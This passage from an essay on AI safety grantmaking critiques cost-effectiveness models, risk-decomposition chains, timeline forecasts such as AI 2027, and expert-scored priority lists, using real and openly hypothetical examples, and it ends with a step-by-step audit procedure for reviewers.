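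Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen's ranking of AI safety video channels had similar problems. They gave Michaël Trazzi's TikTok account a score of 18 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Trazzi replied that they had underestimated his viewing time tenfold and had put his costs at $24,000 when they were $8,000, and he calculated a score of 389. Abramovitch answered that he had asked for viewing time and received only view counts. He also defended the higher cost, which he now put at $26,000, arguing that it should include the weeks Trazzi had worked unpaid.

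Using $26,000 and 4.15 million minutes, Trazzi got 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, so most of the correction holds despite the disagreement about cost. He also labeled the figure of 18 inconsistently, calling it quality-adjusted when he compared it with 389 and plain viewer-minutes per dollar when he compared it with 160. Writing the unit beside every number would have made this mistake obvious.

Other rows had errors of a similar size. The ranking credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's whole channel. The podcast itself had closer to 1 million. Robert Miles, another creator, calculated that the ranking understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, partly because it left out videos he made for someone else's channel. Before publishing, an analyst can send each row to the person it describes and ask whether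 the costs and results cover the same work over the same period. Creators want high scores, so the analyst should ask for records as well as totals.

### Proxies

Even accurate counts of viewer-minutes may measure the wrong thing. Abramovitch had written that a funder really wants to buy action, such as career changes and letters to the government. Trazzi (2025) responds in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* with the case of Siliconversations, a small channel that the ranking left out. One of its videos urged people to email their representatives about AI risk. It had at most 80,000 views, and viewers sent more than 2,000 emails, or at least 2.5 per 100 views.

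A larger channel, Rational Animations, made a video with ControlAI, the campaign group whose email tool Siliconversations had used. The video got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi heard from both organisations that it led to many fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would be only about 0.14 per 100 views.

Emails are also a proxy. Someone may watch videos for years before changing career, and counting emails would miss the videos' effect. A creator paid per email could also push viewers to send messages that no representative reads. To test a proxy, a reviewer can look for a realistic case in which it rises without any progress toward the goal. For instance, A's researchers might double the number of failures their method catches on a standard test without catching any more of the failures that could lead to a catastrophe. Quality-adjusted research years have the same weakness if the relevance weights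 are wrong.

### Long chains

The best-known decomposition of AI risk is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability of six premises by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan and have advanced capabilities | 65% |
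| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

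Some critics thought the method itself had made the number too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In his view, people who divide an event into many stages don't fully imagine how different the world would be if the early stages had happened. They also avoid probabilities near 100% and forget other routes to the same outcome. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance of clearing each one, which made his overall chance 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has cleared four hurdles probably has a better than 50% chance of clearing the fifth. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a similar objection and thought the risk was far higher.

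Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities were 90% of its correct value, the corrected product would be about 8.7%. But an estimate from a long chain can also be too high. Karnofsky worried, in the case of cryonics, that an analyst may overlook a necessary premise, and adding one lowers the product. The number of stages therefore doesn't show which way an estimate is biased.

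A reviewer can merge the stages into two or three, estimate those from scratch, and compare the result with the original. The reviewer can also write a chain of stages for the opposite outcome. If six stages give a 5% chance of catastrophe and another six give a 60% chance of safety, at least one chain contains a mistake, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

The chains for A and B have the same five factors, so a habit of choosing low probabilities lowers both estimates and partly cancels when they are compared. This bias would stop cancelling if a reviewer split B's 1% chance of a new result into several required steps but kept A's 5% as a single factor. The reviewer should also look for routes the model omits, such as the partial success that raised B's estimate from 2.4 basis points to 3.9.

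### Point estimates

Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Each chance averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives an overall risk of 25%. But the four possible combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The risk is under 10% in three of the four cases and is never close to 25%.

Bates made this point about AI in a 2022 essay for a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. He argued that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is below 3%. He acknowledged that this claim was radical, since the contest treated 7% to 35% as the reasonable range.

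Commenters on Bates mostly disputed his use of a geometric mean. One defended the geometric mean of the odds as a good default, with exceptions, for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people. When several forecasters have noisy opinions about one risk, a geometric mean stops a single extreme opinion from dominating. The two-factor example is different because its four risks are possibilities with known chances, so the right average is the arithmetic mean, 25%.

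Bates also kept the structure of his model fixed and varied only the inputs, so his results don't measure the error from a missing route. But the spread he reported shows how much an estimate could still change. In the two-factor example, finding out about either factor would move the risk from 25% to 5% or 45%. A reader given only the 25% figure would have no reason to expect that change.

When a model contains only point estimates, a reviewer should ask whether each one is a mean or a median. Using medians for A and B would cut B's lead from a factor of 4.8 to about 2, even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

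### Dependent inputs

Multiplying averages gives the right expected value only if the inputs are uncorrelated. For two inputs X and Y, the general formula is:

average of X × Y = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive if the inputs tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. In the example above, suppose both factors depend on the same unknown cause, so they are either both 10% or both 90%. The risk is then 1% or 81%, with an average of 41% instead of 25%. If one factor is always 10% and the other 90%, the risk is 9% whichever is higher.

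Agenda B could have this problem. Suppose, again with stipulated numbers, that AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. If it is slow, B has a 1.8% chance of a new result and developers have an 80% chance of adopting it. If it is fast, the chances are 0.2% and 20%. The averages are still 1% and 50%, but the chance of both a new result and its adoption is 0.74%, not the 0.5% obtained by multiplying the averages. B's estimate therefore rises from 2.4 basis points to about 3.6. Running a simulation more times won't correct this error if it draws the two inputs independently.

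Some dependencies don't affect the ranking. For example, developers in a race may be both more likely to cause a catastrophe and less likely to adopt safety methods. If the chance of catastrophe is 18% when adoption is 20%, and 2% when adoption is 80%, both agendas lose about half their value and B is still 4.8 times as good as A.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises "linear" models of AI risk for a related reason. In the model he focuses on, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, humanity survives if any one of several safeguards works. Grossi argues that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give doom a higher probability than the model first suggests, because of how the safeguards relate to each other. To illustrate, four independent safeguards that each have a 50% chance of failing will all fail about 6% of the time. But if all four depend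 on governments acting in time, they could all fail 50% of the time.

To check whether a model's inputs depend on each other, a reviewer can name two or three factors that would change several inputs at once, such as the speed of AI progress or the attitude of developers. The reviewer then fills in the whole chain for each case and averages the results.

### Omitted effects

Every factor in the chain for A and B is positive, so the formula can't produce a negative number. An agenda that increases risk would still appear to reduce it slightly.

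Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Alignment researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that its benefits outweighed the harm of modestly speeding up AI. Critics replied that ChatGPT's success had drawn heavy investment into the industry. Christiano and his critics disagreed mainly about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

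Even a small acceleration of AI progress can matter. Suppose each month sooner that dangerous AI arrives adds 5 basis points of risk, because people have less time to prepare. If giving A $10 million also made dangerous AI arrive three days sooner, the added risk would cancel A's benefit of 0.5 basis points.

An effect can also have the wrong sign. Developers who adopt A's method may feel safer and drop another precaution. If one adoption in five goes this way and adds as much risk as a successful adoption removes, A's value falls by 40%, from 0.5 basis points to 0.3. A reviewer should add a branch for harm to every chain, even if the branch's first number is only a guess.

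The philosopher David Thorstad has drawn attention to a different omission, which affects the value of the future. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that preventing a catastrophe this century doesn't protect humanity from catastrophes in later ones. Suppose the risk in every century is *r*, and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. If humanity survives this one, the expected value is:

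v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v / r

If every century carries the same risk *r* and is worth *v*, the expected value of the future is *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, that is only five centuries' worth of value. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so it is worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *f* × *v*. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one century. An analyst who assumes that survivors will have a million safe centuries enormously overstates the benefit.

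The usual reply is that humanity may be in an especially dangerous period, after which the risk will fall. Thorstad accepts that this would make the future much more valuable, but argues that the fall would have to be steep and long-lasting, and that the case for expecting such a fall is weak. Some people who work on AI expect advanced systems to make later centuries safer, so their models need to include this assumption as a separate input.

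Later risks don't affect the choice between A and B if both agendas only make this century safer, because the value of the future cancels out of the comparison. They would matter if B's solution kept working for centuries while A's method became obsolete with the current generation of AI.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A calculation can give a probability so small that the chance of a mistake in it matters more than the result. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), partly in response to assurances that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the safety argument is sound, then:

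P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the risk is one in 1,000. The chance of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times as high as the original estimate.

American weapons designers made a serious mistake of this kind before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. They treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert, but it reacted, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

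The argument changes very low estimates of AI risk much more than high ones. Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's six premises a 10% chance gets a risk of one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the premises miss a route to catastrophe, and that route carries a 1% risk, it adds 500 in a million. The same doubt hardly changes a 10% estimate. Doubt about the model also lowers B's value only moderately. If the chain has a 30% chance of being badly wrong, and B would then be worth 0.1 basis points, B's expected value falls from 2.4 to 1.7 basis points.

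The weak point is P(X given not A), the probability of X if the argument fails, because the analyst usually has to estimate it without a model. A rough estimate is enough to reject a claim that some risk is one in a billion, but not to establish that it is one in a million. A reviewer who sees an extremely small probability should ask how often calculations of that kind turn out to be wrong, and treat that error rate as a rough lower limit on the probability the calculation can support.

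### The choice of curve

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which an AI company automates its own research within about two years. Its forecasters also published a model of when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of the company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extends a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, here 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. The forecasters gave about 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the previous one.

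titotal published a long critique of the model. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon on the same date whether today's AI can manage 15 minutes of work or 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters had also given the 10% figure no range. titotal then fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the same 11 data points. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other reached a few months.

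The forecasters' reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), agrees that many curves fit the data but defends the accelerating one. An AI that outperformed people on coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and skills such as planning and correcting mistakes carry over from one long task to another. The forecasters now think they should have given the curve more than 45%. They add that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is.

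This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example. It also confirms that the forecast date depends heavily on the acceleration rate, which the forecasters chose mostly from conceptual arguments and intuition. A reader who doesn't share those intuitions has little reason to accept the date.

Running the model backwards exposed a mistake, because it implied that AI had slowed research in 2022. The forecasters had meant the extra speed from AI to grow from 10% at the start to 750% once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway there, researchers should have been working 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code gave 3.06 because it interpolated between the full multipliers, 1.1 and 8.5. This bug alone had made the median date about nine months earlier.

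The corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together with a few of the forecasters' own, moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500, which is very little for corrections that helped move the median by two years.

They later replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original did, and attributes more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence about AI. The new model's median is late 2030, but one forecaster, Eli Lifland, uses mid-2032 in his own forecast, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

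The revised model is still very sensitive to the curve. METR, which measured the time horizons, notes in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing the acceleration parameter alone can move the predicted date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the revised model, and doesn't use time horizons. Its median date for the automation of more than 99% of AI research is 2032. The broad agreement between two such different models is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't independent, because METR took some of its inputs from other timeline models.

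The choice of curve matters in older fields too. GiveWell assumed that children who receive deworming treatment earn more for 40 years, with no decline in the benefit. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* objects that assuming no decline conflicts with data from the main study GiveWell relies on. If the benefit shrank by 5% a year, the total over 40 years would equal only about 17 years at the initial level.

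The estimate for agenda A extrapolates from earlier results, so it also depends on the choice of curve. Suppose A's method caught 40% of test failures in its first year, 50% in its second and 58% in its third. A straight line rising nine points a year passes an impossible 100% five years later. If each year's gain is instead four fifths of the previous one, the method levels off at 90%. The two curves differ by less than three points in the fourth year, so the choice hardly affects a one-year grant, but it matters a great deal for a ten-year plan. A reviewer can extend each curve to see whether it gives an impossible result, compare its values for past dates with known results, and check whether another curve that fits equally well changes the ranking.

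### An audit for one afternoon

A reviewer with four hours can't check everything. This order starts with the questions that take longest to answer, then moves to the mistakes that are easiest to find.

1. **Send questions (15 minutes).** Ask the people who supplied the most important inputs what each number counts, for example people at risk or people affected. They may need the afternoon to reply.
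2. **Recalculate the result (30 minutes).** Use a calculator and the written description, with a unit beside every number. Make sure that costs and benefits cover the same work. If the answer doesn't match the published one, find out why before going further. titotal found that one curve described in the *AI 2027* documentation had no effect on the simulation, because the forecasters had entered their own dates instead.
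3. **Trace the largest source of value (60 minutes).** Find the input or pathway that contributes most of the benefit and open its original source. Then work out something else it implies that other people have measured, like the 11.2 million healthy years in the deworming case.
4. **Test the proxy (20 minutes).** Describe a realistic case in which the measured quantity rises and the risk of catastrophe doesn't fall.
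5. **Look for missing branches (30 minutes).** Consider harm, faster AI progress and partial success, and treat every agenda the same way. A branch for partial success that appears only under B will favour B.
6. **Change the structure (45 minutes).** Merge the chain into two stages, replace the curve with another that fits, and run the model backwards if it makes forecasts.
7. **Look for common causes (20 minutes).** Fill in the chain once for fast AI progress and once for slow progress, then average the results.
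8. **Write down each correction and its effect on the ranking (20 minutes).** Include the ones that raise an estimate. Crouch warned after the deworming case that a reviewer who looks only for errors that flatter a programme will make it seem worse than it is. If every correction so far has hurt B, the reviewer should spend the last few minutes looking for one that would help it.

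## Using expert scores in place of a causal model

A causal chain takes about an hour to write and an afternoon to check. Few funders can spend that long on each of a hundred possible projects, and for many projects nobody could do better than guess at the numbers. A common compromise is to have experts rate every project on a few criteria, such as importance and difficulty, and to combine the ratings with a formula. Like cluster thinking, this draws on several opinions, but it weighs them by a fixed rule.

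### Formulas and expert judgement

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. To predict which patients will relapse, for example, a hospital can have a clinician study each file and form an overall impression, or have a clerk enter the same facts into an equation. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies of a wide range of outcomes and found that equations were almost always at least as accurate as experts.

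*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the average advantage of formulas over clinicians at about 10%. Formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (Pollock) reports that no more than 5% of the 136 studies favoured the clinician. So the formula usually tied or won modestly. Formulas also cost less and give the same answer every time.

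The formula can be crude. In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes tested linear models that put the facts on a common scale and add them up with equal weights. Some of his models used random weights, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. These models often predicted better than experts. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them. His results are encouraging for a funder who lacks the data to calculate the best weights.

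However, these studies drew on many similar cases with known outcomes, which AI safety research lacks. Researchers could see which patients relapsed, then check the equation's and the clinicians' predictions against those outcomes. A safety funder has a few dozen very different agendas and no such results. Equal weights solve part of the problem, because they don't have to be estimated from past data. But somebody still has to know which facts predict success, and that knowledge usually comes from earlier cases.

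The inputs also differ, since a clinical formula often uses facts such as age or a test score, while an AI priority score uses experts' opinions about importance, which is much of what the score is supposed to estimate. If the experts misjudge importance, the formula preserves their mistake. The psychological evidence is a good reason to combine ratings by a fixed rule instead of asking a panel for its overall impression, but it can't show that the resulting order is correct.

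### How well grantmakers predict their own grants

Funders' own short-term predictions do give them one set of repeated cases with known outcomes. Open Philanthropy's staff often attached forecasts to a grant recommendation, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, checked how these turned out. By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the organisation's causes. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and they had marked 743 as true or false.

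The predictions were reasonably well calibrated, so events the staff considered 30% likely, for example, happened about 30% of the time. The main exception was predictions made with at least 90% confidence. Only slightly more than half of these came true, but there were just eight of them, so the evidence of overconfidence is limited.

Prieto also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. That is close to the 0.21 achieved by untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. The score has three parts:

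0.217 = 0.250 + 0.004 − 0.037

The first number measures how hard the events were to predict, and it is near its maximum because about half of them happened. The second is a small penalty for imperfect calibration. The third is a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and it could have been as high as 0.25. So the staff's forecasts were well calibrated but did little to distinguish the grants that would reach their milestones from those that wouldn't. Most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes, and Prieto was unsure whether better ones would be worth the time.

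The person who made a prediction usually also scored it later, which leaves room for generous scoring. Some predictions were about the funder's own opinion, such as whether it would want to renew the grant. None of Prieto's examples measures a reduction in risk. GiveWell ran a similar check on 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023, and thought its score was reasonable but that it still had a lot to improve.

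This record is some evidence for using grantmakers' estimates of near-term steps, such as whether agenda A's researchers will deliver an improved method within two years, but not for using their estimates of how much risk the method would remove.

### Two scored lists

Two recent projects used expert scores to rank a large part of the field. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. The survey came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Respondents chose the categories they knew and said how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

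- Importance: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. Forecasting which new capabilities will emerge as models grow scored highest, at 5 × 4.25 = 21.25. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities also scored well, and traditional machine-learning theory scored lowest.

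Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, used a more elaborate method. The agenda, published in July 2026, was led by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and RAND, a research institute. Five interviews helped the researchers draw up a first list of 60 projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop, added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts scored the effort each project would take, including the difficulty of coordinating people. Two researchers counted the existing efforts they could find in public sources. They combined the results for 68 projects as follows:

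cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The ten most important projects and the ten most cost-effective ones were almost entirely different. Gekker and colleagues count two projects in both lists: protocols for auditing AI companies, and a risk management framework for AI agents. But the framework ranked eleventh in their importance scores before they merged some overlapping projects, so the original lists shared one project.

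### How the formula determines the order

The paper prints importance and cost-effectiveness for 20 of the 68 projects but not the effort scores or the counts of existing work. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the denominator:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | 3.8 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
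| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 39 |
| National strategy to deter theft of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 | 260 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | about 1,500 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |

Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect a model's weights and data while the model is running. It scored nearly five times as high on importance as the resource hub, a public collection of guides and tools. But its denominator is more than 400 times as large, so the hub ranks first on cost-effectiveness and confidential computing ranks last of the 20. (The last two denominators are approximate because the paper rounds cost-effectiveness to two decimal places.)

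Importance varies by a factor of only about five across the 20 projects, so it has little influence on their order. Ranking them by their denominators alone would give nine of the same top ten. Gekker and colleagues say that the count of existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors, so the seven effort scorers largely determined the ranking. The main purpose of the exercise was to gather the opinions of the 14 workshop participants, but these had much less effect.

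This may be right. If confidential computing takes hundreds of times as much effort, a funder should want it to achieve hundreds of times as much. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* reasonably concludes that many of the most important projects are also among the hardest. But the formula, like the Center for AI Safety's estimate for conference socials, gives the return on a project as a whole, not on the next dollar. It may be worth giving the hub its first $200,000 and nothing after that.

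The "+1" in the formula divides a project's value equally among the existing efforts and the new one. Gekker and colleagues call this a counterfactual adjustment, but it gives the new project an average share. If nine groups already work on a problem, a tenth gets a tenth of the credit. Its counterfactual value is close to zero if the other nine would solve the problem anyway, and much higher than a tenth if the solution needs all ten.

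The 2025 survey ranked confidential computing very differently, placing it 23rd of the 76 areas with enough ratings, with 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. Both panels thought it important, ranking it fourth on importance in the security agenda and tied for seventh in the survey. Much of the difference in overall ranking comes from the formulas. In the survey, a tractability rating between 1 and 5 can change an area's score by a factor of five at most, while in the security agenda the effort scores and existing efforts can change it by a factor of hundreds.

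O'Brien and colleagues partly made up for this by publishing a second list of areas that respondents thought important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. Controls on who can access a model, for example, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. A single promise score would have hidden such areas from funders who can spend more or wait longer.

### What a five is worth

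The workshop's importance scores are not averages of the original ratings. Gekker and colleagues first converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match how the scoring guide described each rating. They illustrate the effect with a panel of ten in which seven people rate a project 4 and three rate it 5. The original average is 4.3. After the conversion, it is:

(7 × 10 + 3 × 100) / 10 = 37

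Three people therefore supply 30 of the 37 points. The standard deviation rises from 0.48 to 43.5, which is larger than the average, even though the raters disagreed only slightly. If all ten people had rated the project 4, it would have scored 10.

The converted average mostly reflects how many raters chose 5. With 14 raters, changing one rating from 4 to 5 raises a project's average by 90/14, or about 6.4 points. The projects ranked first and tenth on importance are 11.7 points apart, so two such changes could move the tenth project to the top.

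The choice of scale can also reverse the ranking of agendas A and B. Suppose ten experts all rate A 4, while three rate B 5 and seven rate it 2. (All the numbers for A and B are hypothetical.) A has the higher average on the original scale, 4.0 to 2.9, but B has the higher average on the converted scale, 30 to 10.

Both scales depend on an assumption about how much more a 5 is worth than a 4. On the original scale, a 5 is only 25% better, so B's supporters can't use it to say that B might be worth many times as much as A. The converted scale lets them say that, but using it means assuming that everyone who chose 5 meant ten times as much as a 4. Some workshop participants may have meant that, since they had read the scoring guide, but others may just have wanted to mark their favourites.

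The ratings in the 2025 survey measure how strongly someone agrees that an area would significantly reduce severe harm, not how much harm it would prevent. An expert could strongly agree about two areas while thinking one of them ten times as valuable. Since the threshold for severe harm is 100 deaths, an agenda that might prevent human extinction can't score any higher than one that would prevent a large industrial accident.

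Each area in the survey also had its own small group of raters, and some groups may have been more generous than others. The top area had three ratings for importance and four for tractability. If one importance rating had been 4 instead of 5, the area's promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.83 and it would have dropped to third. The sixth-ranked area, finding capabilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, had 16 ratings on each question, so its score of 18.59 is more reliable. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank, including every area in fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. Leaving them out was sensible, but a reader who sees only the ranking could assume that experts considered them low priorities.

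People who rate their own field, or sell services in it, may also have a stake in the result. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own areas. Irregular sells red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) and security assessments, and its researchers helped design the security agenda's interviews and workshop. Audit protocols and red-teaming specifications came second and third on cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias. If the organisers published individual scores, a funder could also recalculate the ranking without the raters who stand to gain.

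### Asking for relative values

An organiser can also ask experts for ratios directly, instead of converting their ratings into ratios. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) had six researchers compare nine grants four years after Open Philanthropy made them. The researchers estimated the grants' relative value as ranges, such as "A is 2 to 20 times as valuable as B".

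Five of the six people used two methods. In the first, an app showed them pairs of grants and derived a value for each grant from their comparisons. In the second, they compared similar grants with each other and then with a common reference, one year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. To Sempere's surprise, a person's two 90% ranges for the same grant often didn't overlap. For example, one might run from 10 to 100 and the other from 500 to 1,000.

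The same expert gave incompatible answers depending on how Sempere asked, which is a serious problem for any ranking that uses expert numbers. Differences in knowledge might explain why experts disagree with each other, but not why one person's answers conflict. The conflict suggests that the researchers were constructing their estimates during the exercise and that their ranges were too narrow. A funder can check for such inconsistency with little effort by having each expert estimate a few projects twice, using different methods.

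Sempere calculated that the exercise also took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of people's time per grant, about as long as an afternoon spent checking a causal chain. He still thought relative values could be useful for fast, low-stakes evaluations, but recommended modelling the path to impact for important decisions.

He gave a rough example of such a model for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Oxford work that one of the grants supported. He assumed a 12% chance that someone would build human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would then be the one to build it. He also assumed that the centre's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying these gives 12% × 30% × 90% × 5% = 0.16%, or about 16 basis points. Sempere reported 8.1 basis points, apparently because he also multiplied by the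 initial 50%.

He then replaced the numbers with ranges and reported 52 basis points. If the ranges are lognormal, as his notation implies, their means multiply to between five and six basis points, so his result seems about ten times too high. These mistakes support his case for explicit models, because readers can find them by redoing the arithmetic. One researcher in the experiment assigned 71% of the total value of all nine grants to the Oxford grant, and nobody can check that number in the same way.

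In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander used relative values to compare a wider range of things. He asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to value each item in units of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. He received 61 responses and excluded 11, most of them because the respondent had failed a comprehension question. One item was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer for that item implied that an extra researcher was worth $125,000, which Alexander rounded to $100,000. He warned that the answers varied widely and that the results were only a very rough starting point.

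A funder would have to subtract two effects from the $125,000 figure before comparing it with the cost of adding a place at MATS. One commenter said that $100,000 was already four or five times that cost, which makes expanding the programme look like a good investment. Another replied that the survey had asked about a typical graduate, whereas extra money would pay for the next applicant in line, who would probably be weaker. Many people and organisations also contribute to an applicant's development before MATS admits them.

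The results for policy drew stronger criticism. They implied that improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth about the same as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, 32.5 good video explainers or 13 technical academics. A critic who admitted to being biased found this extremely implausible, because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and controls much of the supply of key hardware. Someone else defended the figure, saying that influential think tanks were asking for grants of $2–5 million, so $8 million might buy a five-point improvement.

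That defence is mistaken because an improvement's price can differ from its value. If something worth $100 million can be bought for $8 million, it is an excellent purchase, but its value is still $100 million. Respondents may also have confused price with value.

The unit was also hard to interpret. Alexander had defined the improvement as moving the average US policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes, with each respondent deciding which outcomes were good. One commenter saw little difference between policies in that range and so preferred the explainers. Someone who thought the same five points could determine whether the government regulates AI at all would have valued the improvement far more. The two would disagree about policy, but their survey answers would look like a disagreement about the value of video explainers.

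The published comparisons also combine medians from separate questions. The respondent who gave the median answer on policy may not have given the median answer on video explainers, so possibly nobody in the survey would have traded one for the other at the published rate. An organiser who wants to know how experts would trade policy work against technical research should ask them directly.

### What to do when experts disagree

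Both scored lists report disagreement separately and leave it out of the ranking. Gekker and colleagues use shades from white to red to show how widely the original importance ratings varied. The national deterrence strategy ranked first on importance, but its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.12, above the average of 0.89 for all projects. O'Brien and colleagues list the areas with the most and least agreement. Experts agreed most about finding hidden capabilities and least about building AI systems with architectures that people can verify.

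An average can be misleading when opinions are split. The 12 people who rated verifiable architectures gave average scores of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, which looks like mild approval, but the variances of 2.63 and 2.97 show that some were enthusiastic and others dismissive. Multiplying the two averages to get a promise score can also understate the enthusiasts' case, for the same reason that correlated inputs distort a causal chain. If the people who thought the area important also thought it tractable, the average of the 12 individual promise scores could be as high as 15.6 instead of 13.1. With every other score unchanged, that would lift the area from 45th place to about 24th.

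Sempere had his researchers talk to each other for an hour and then give new estimates. Most of their ranges now overlapped, partly because some had become very wide. One researcher's range for the Oxford grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere regarded the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy, since the researchers may have shared useful knowledge or given in to social pressure. He suggested asking a separate group for independent estimates to find out which. A funder could also keep each person's estimate from before the discussion, to see who had changed their mind and ask why.

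Alexander used medians, which limit the influence of extreme answers. He also tried separating policy specialists from technical ones and giving more weight to people he trusted, but neither changed the results enough to interest him. A median suits a question on which most experts are roughly right and a few are careless. It works badly if a minority knows something important, because the strength of their views doesn't affect it. In the hypothetical panel, the median rating is 4 for A and 2 for B, and both medians would stay the same even if B's three supporters thought B was a thousand times as valuable as A.

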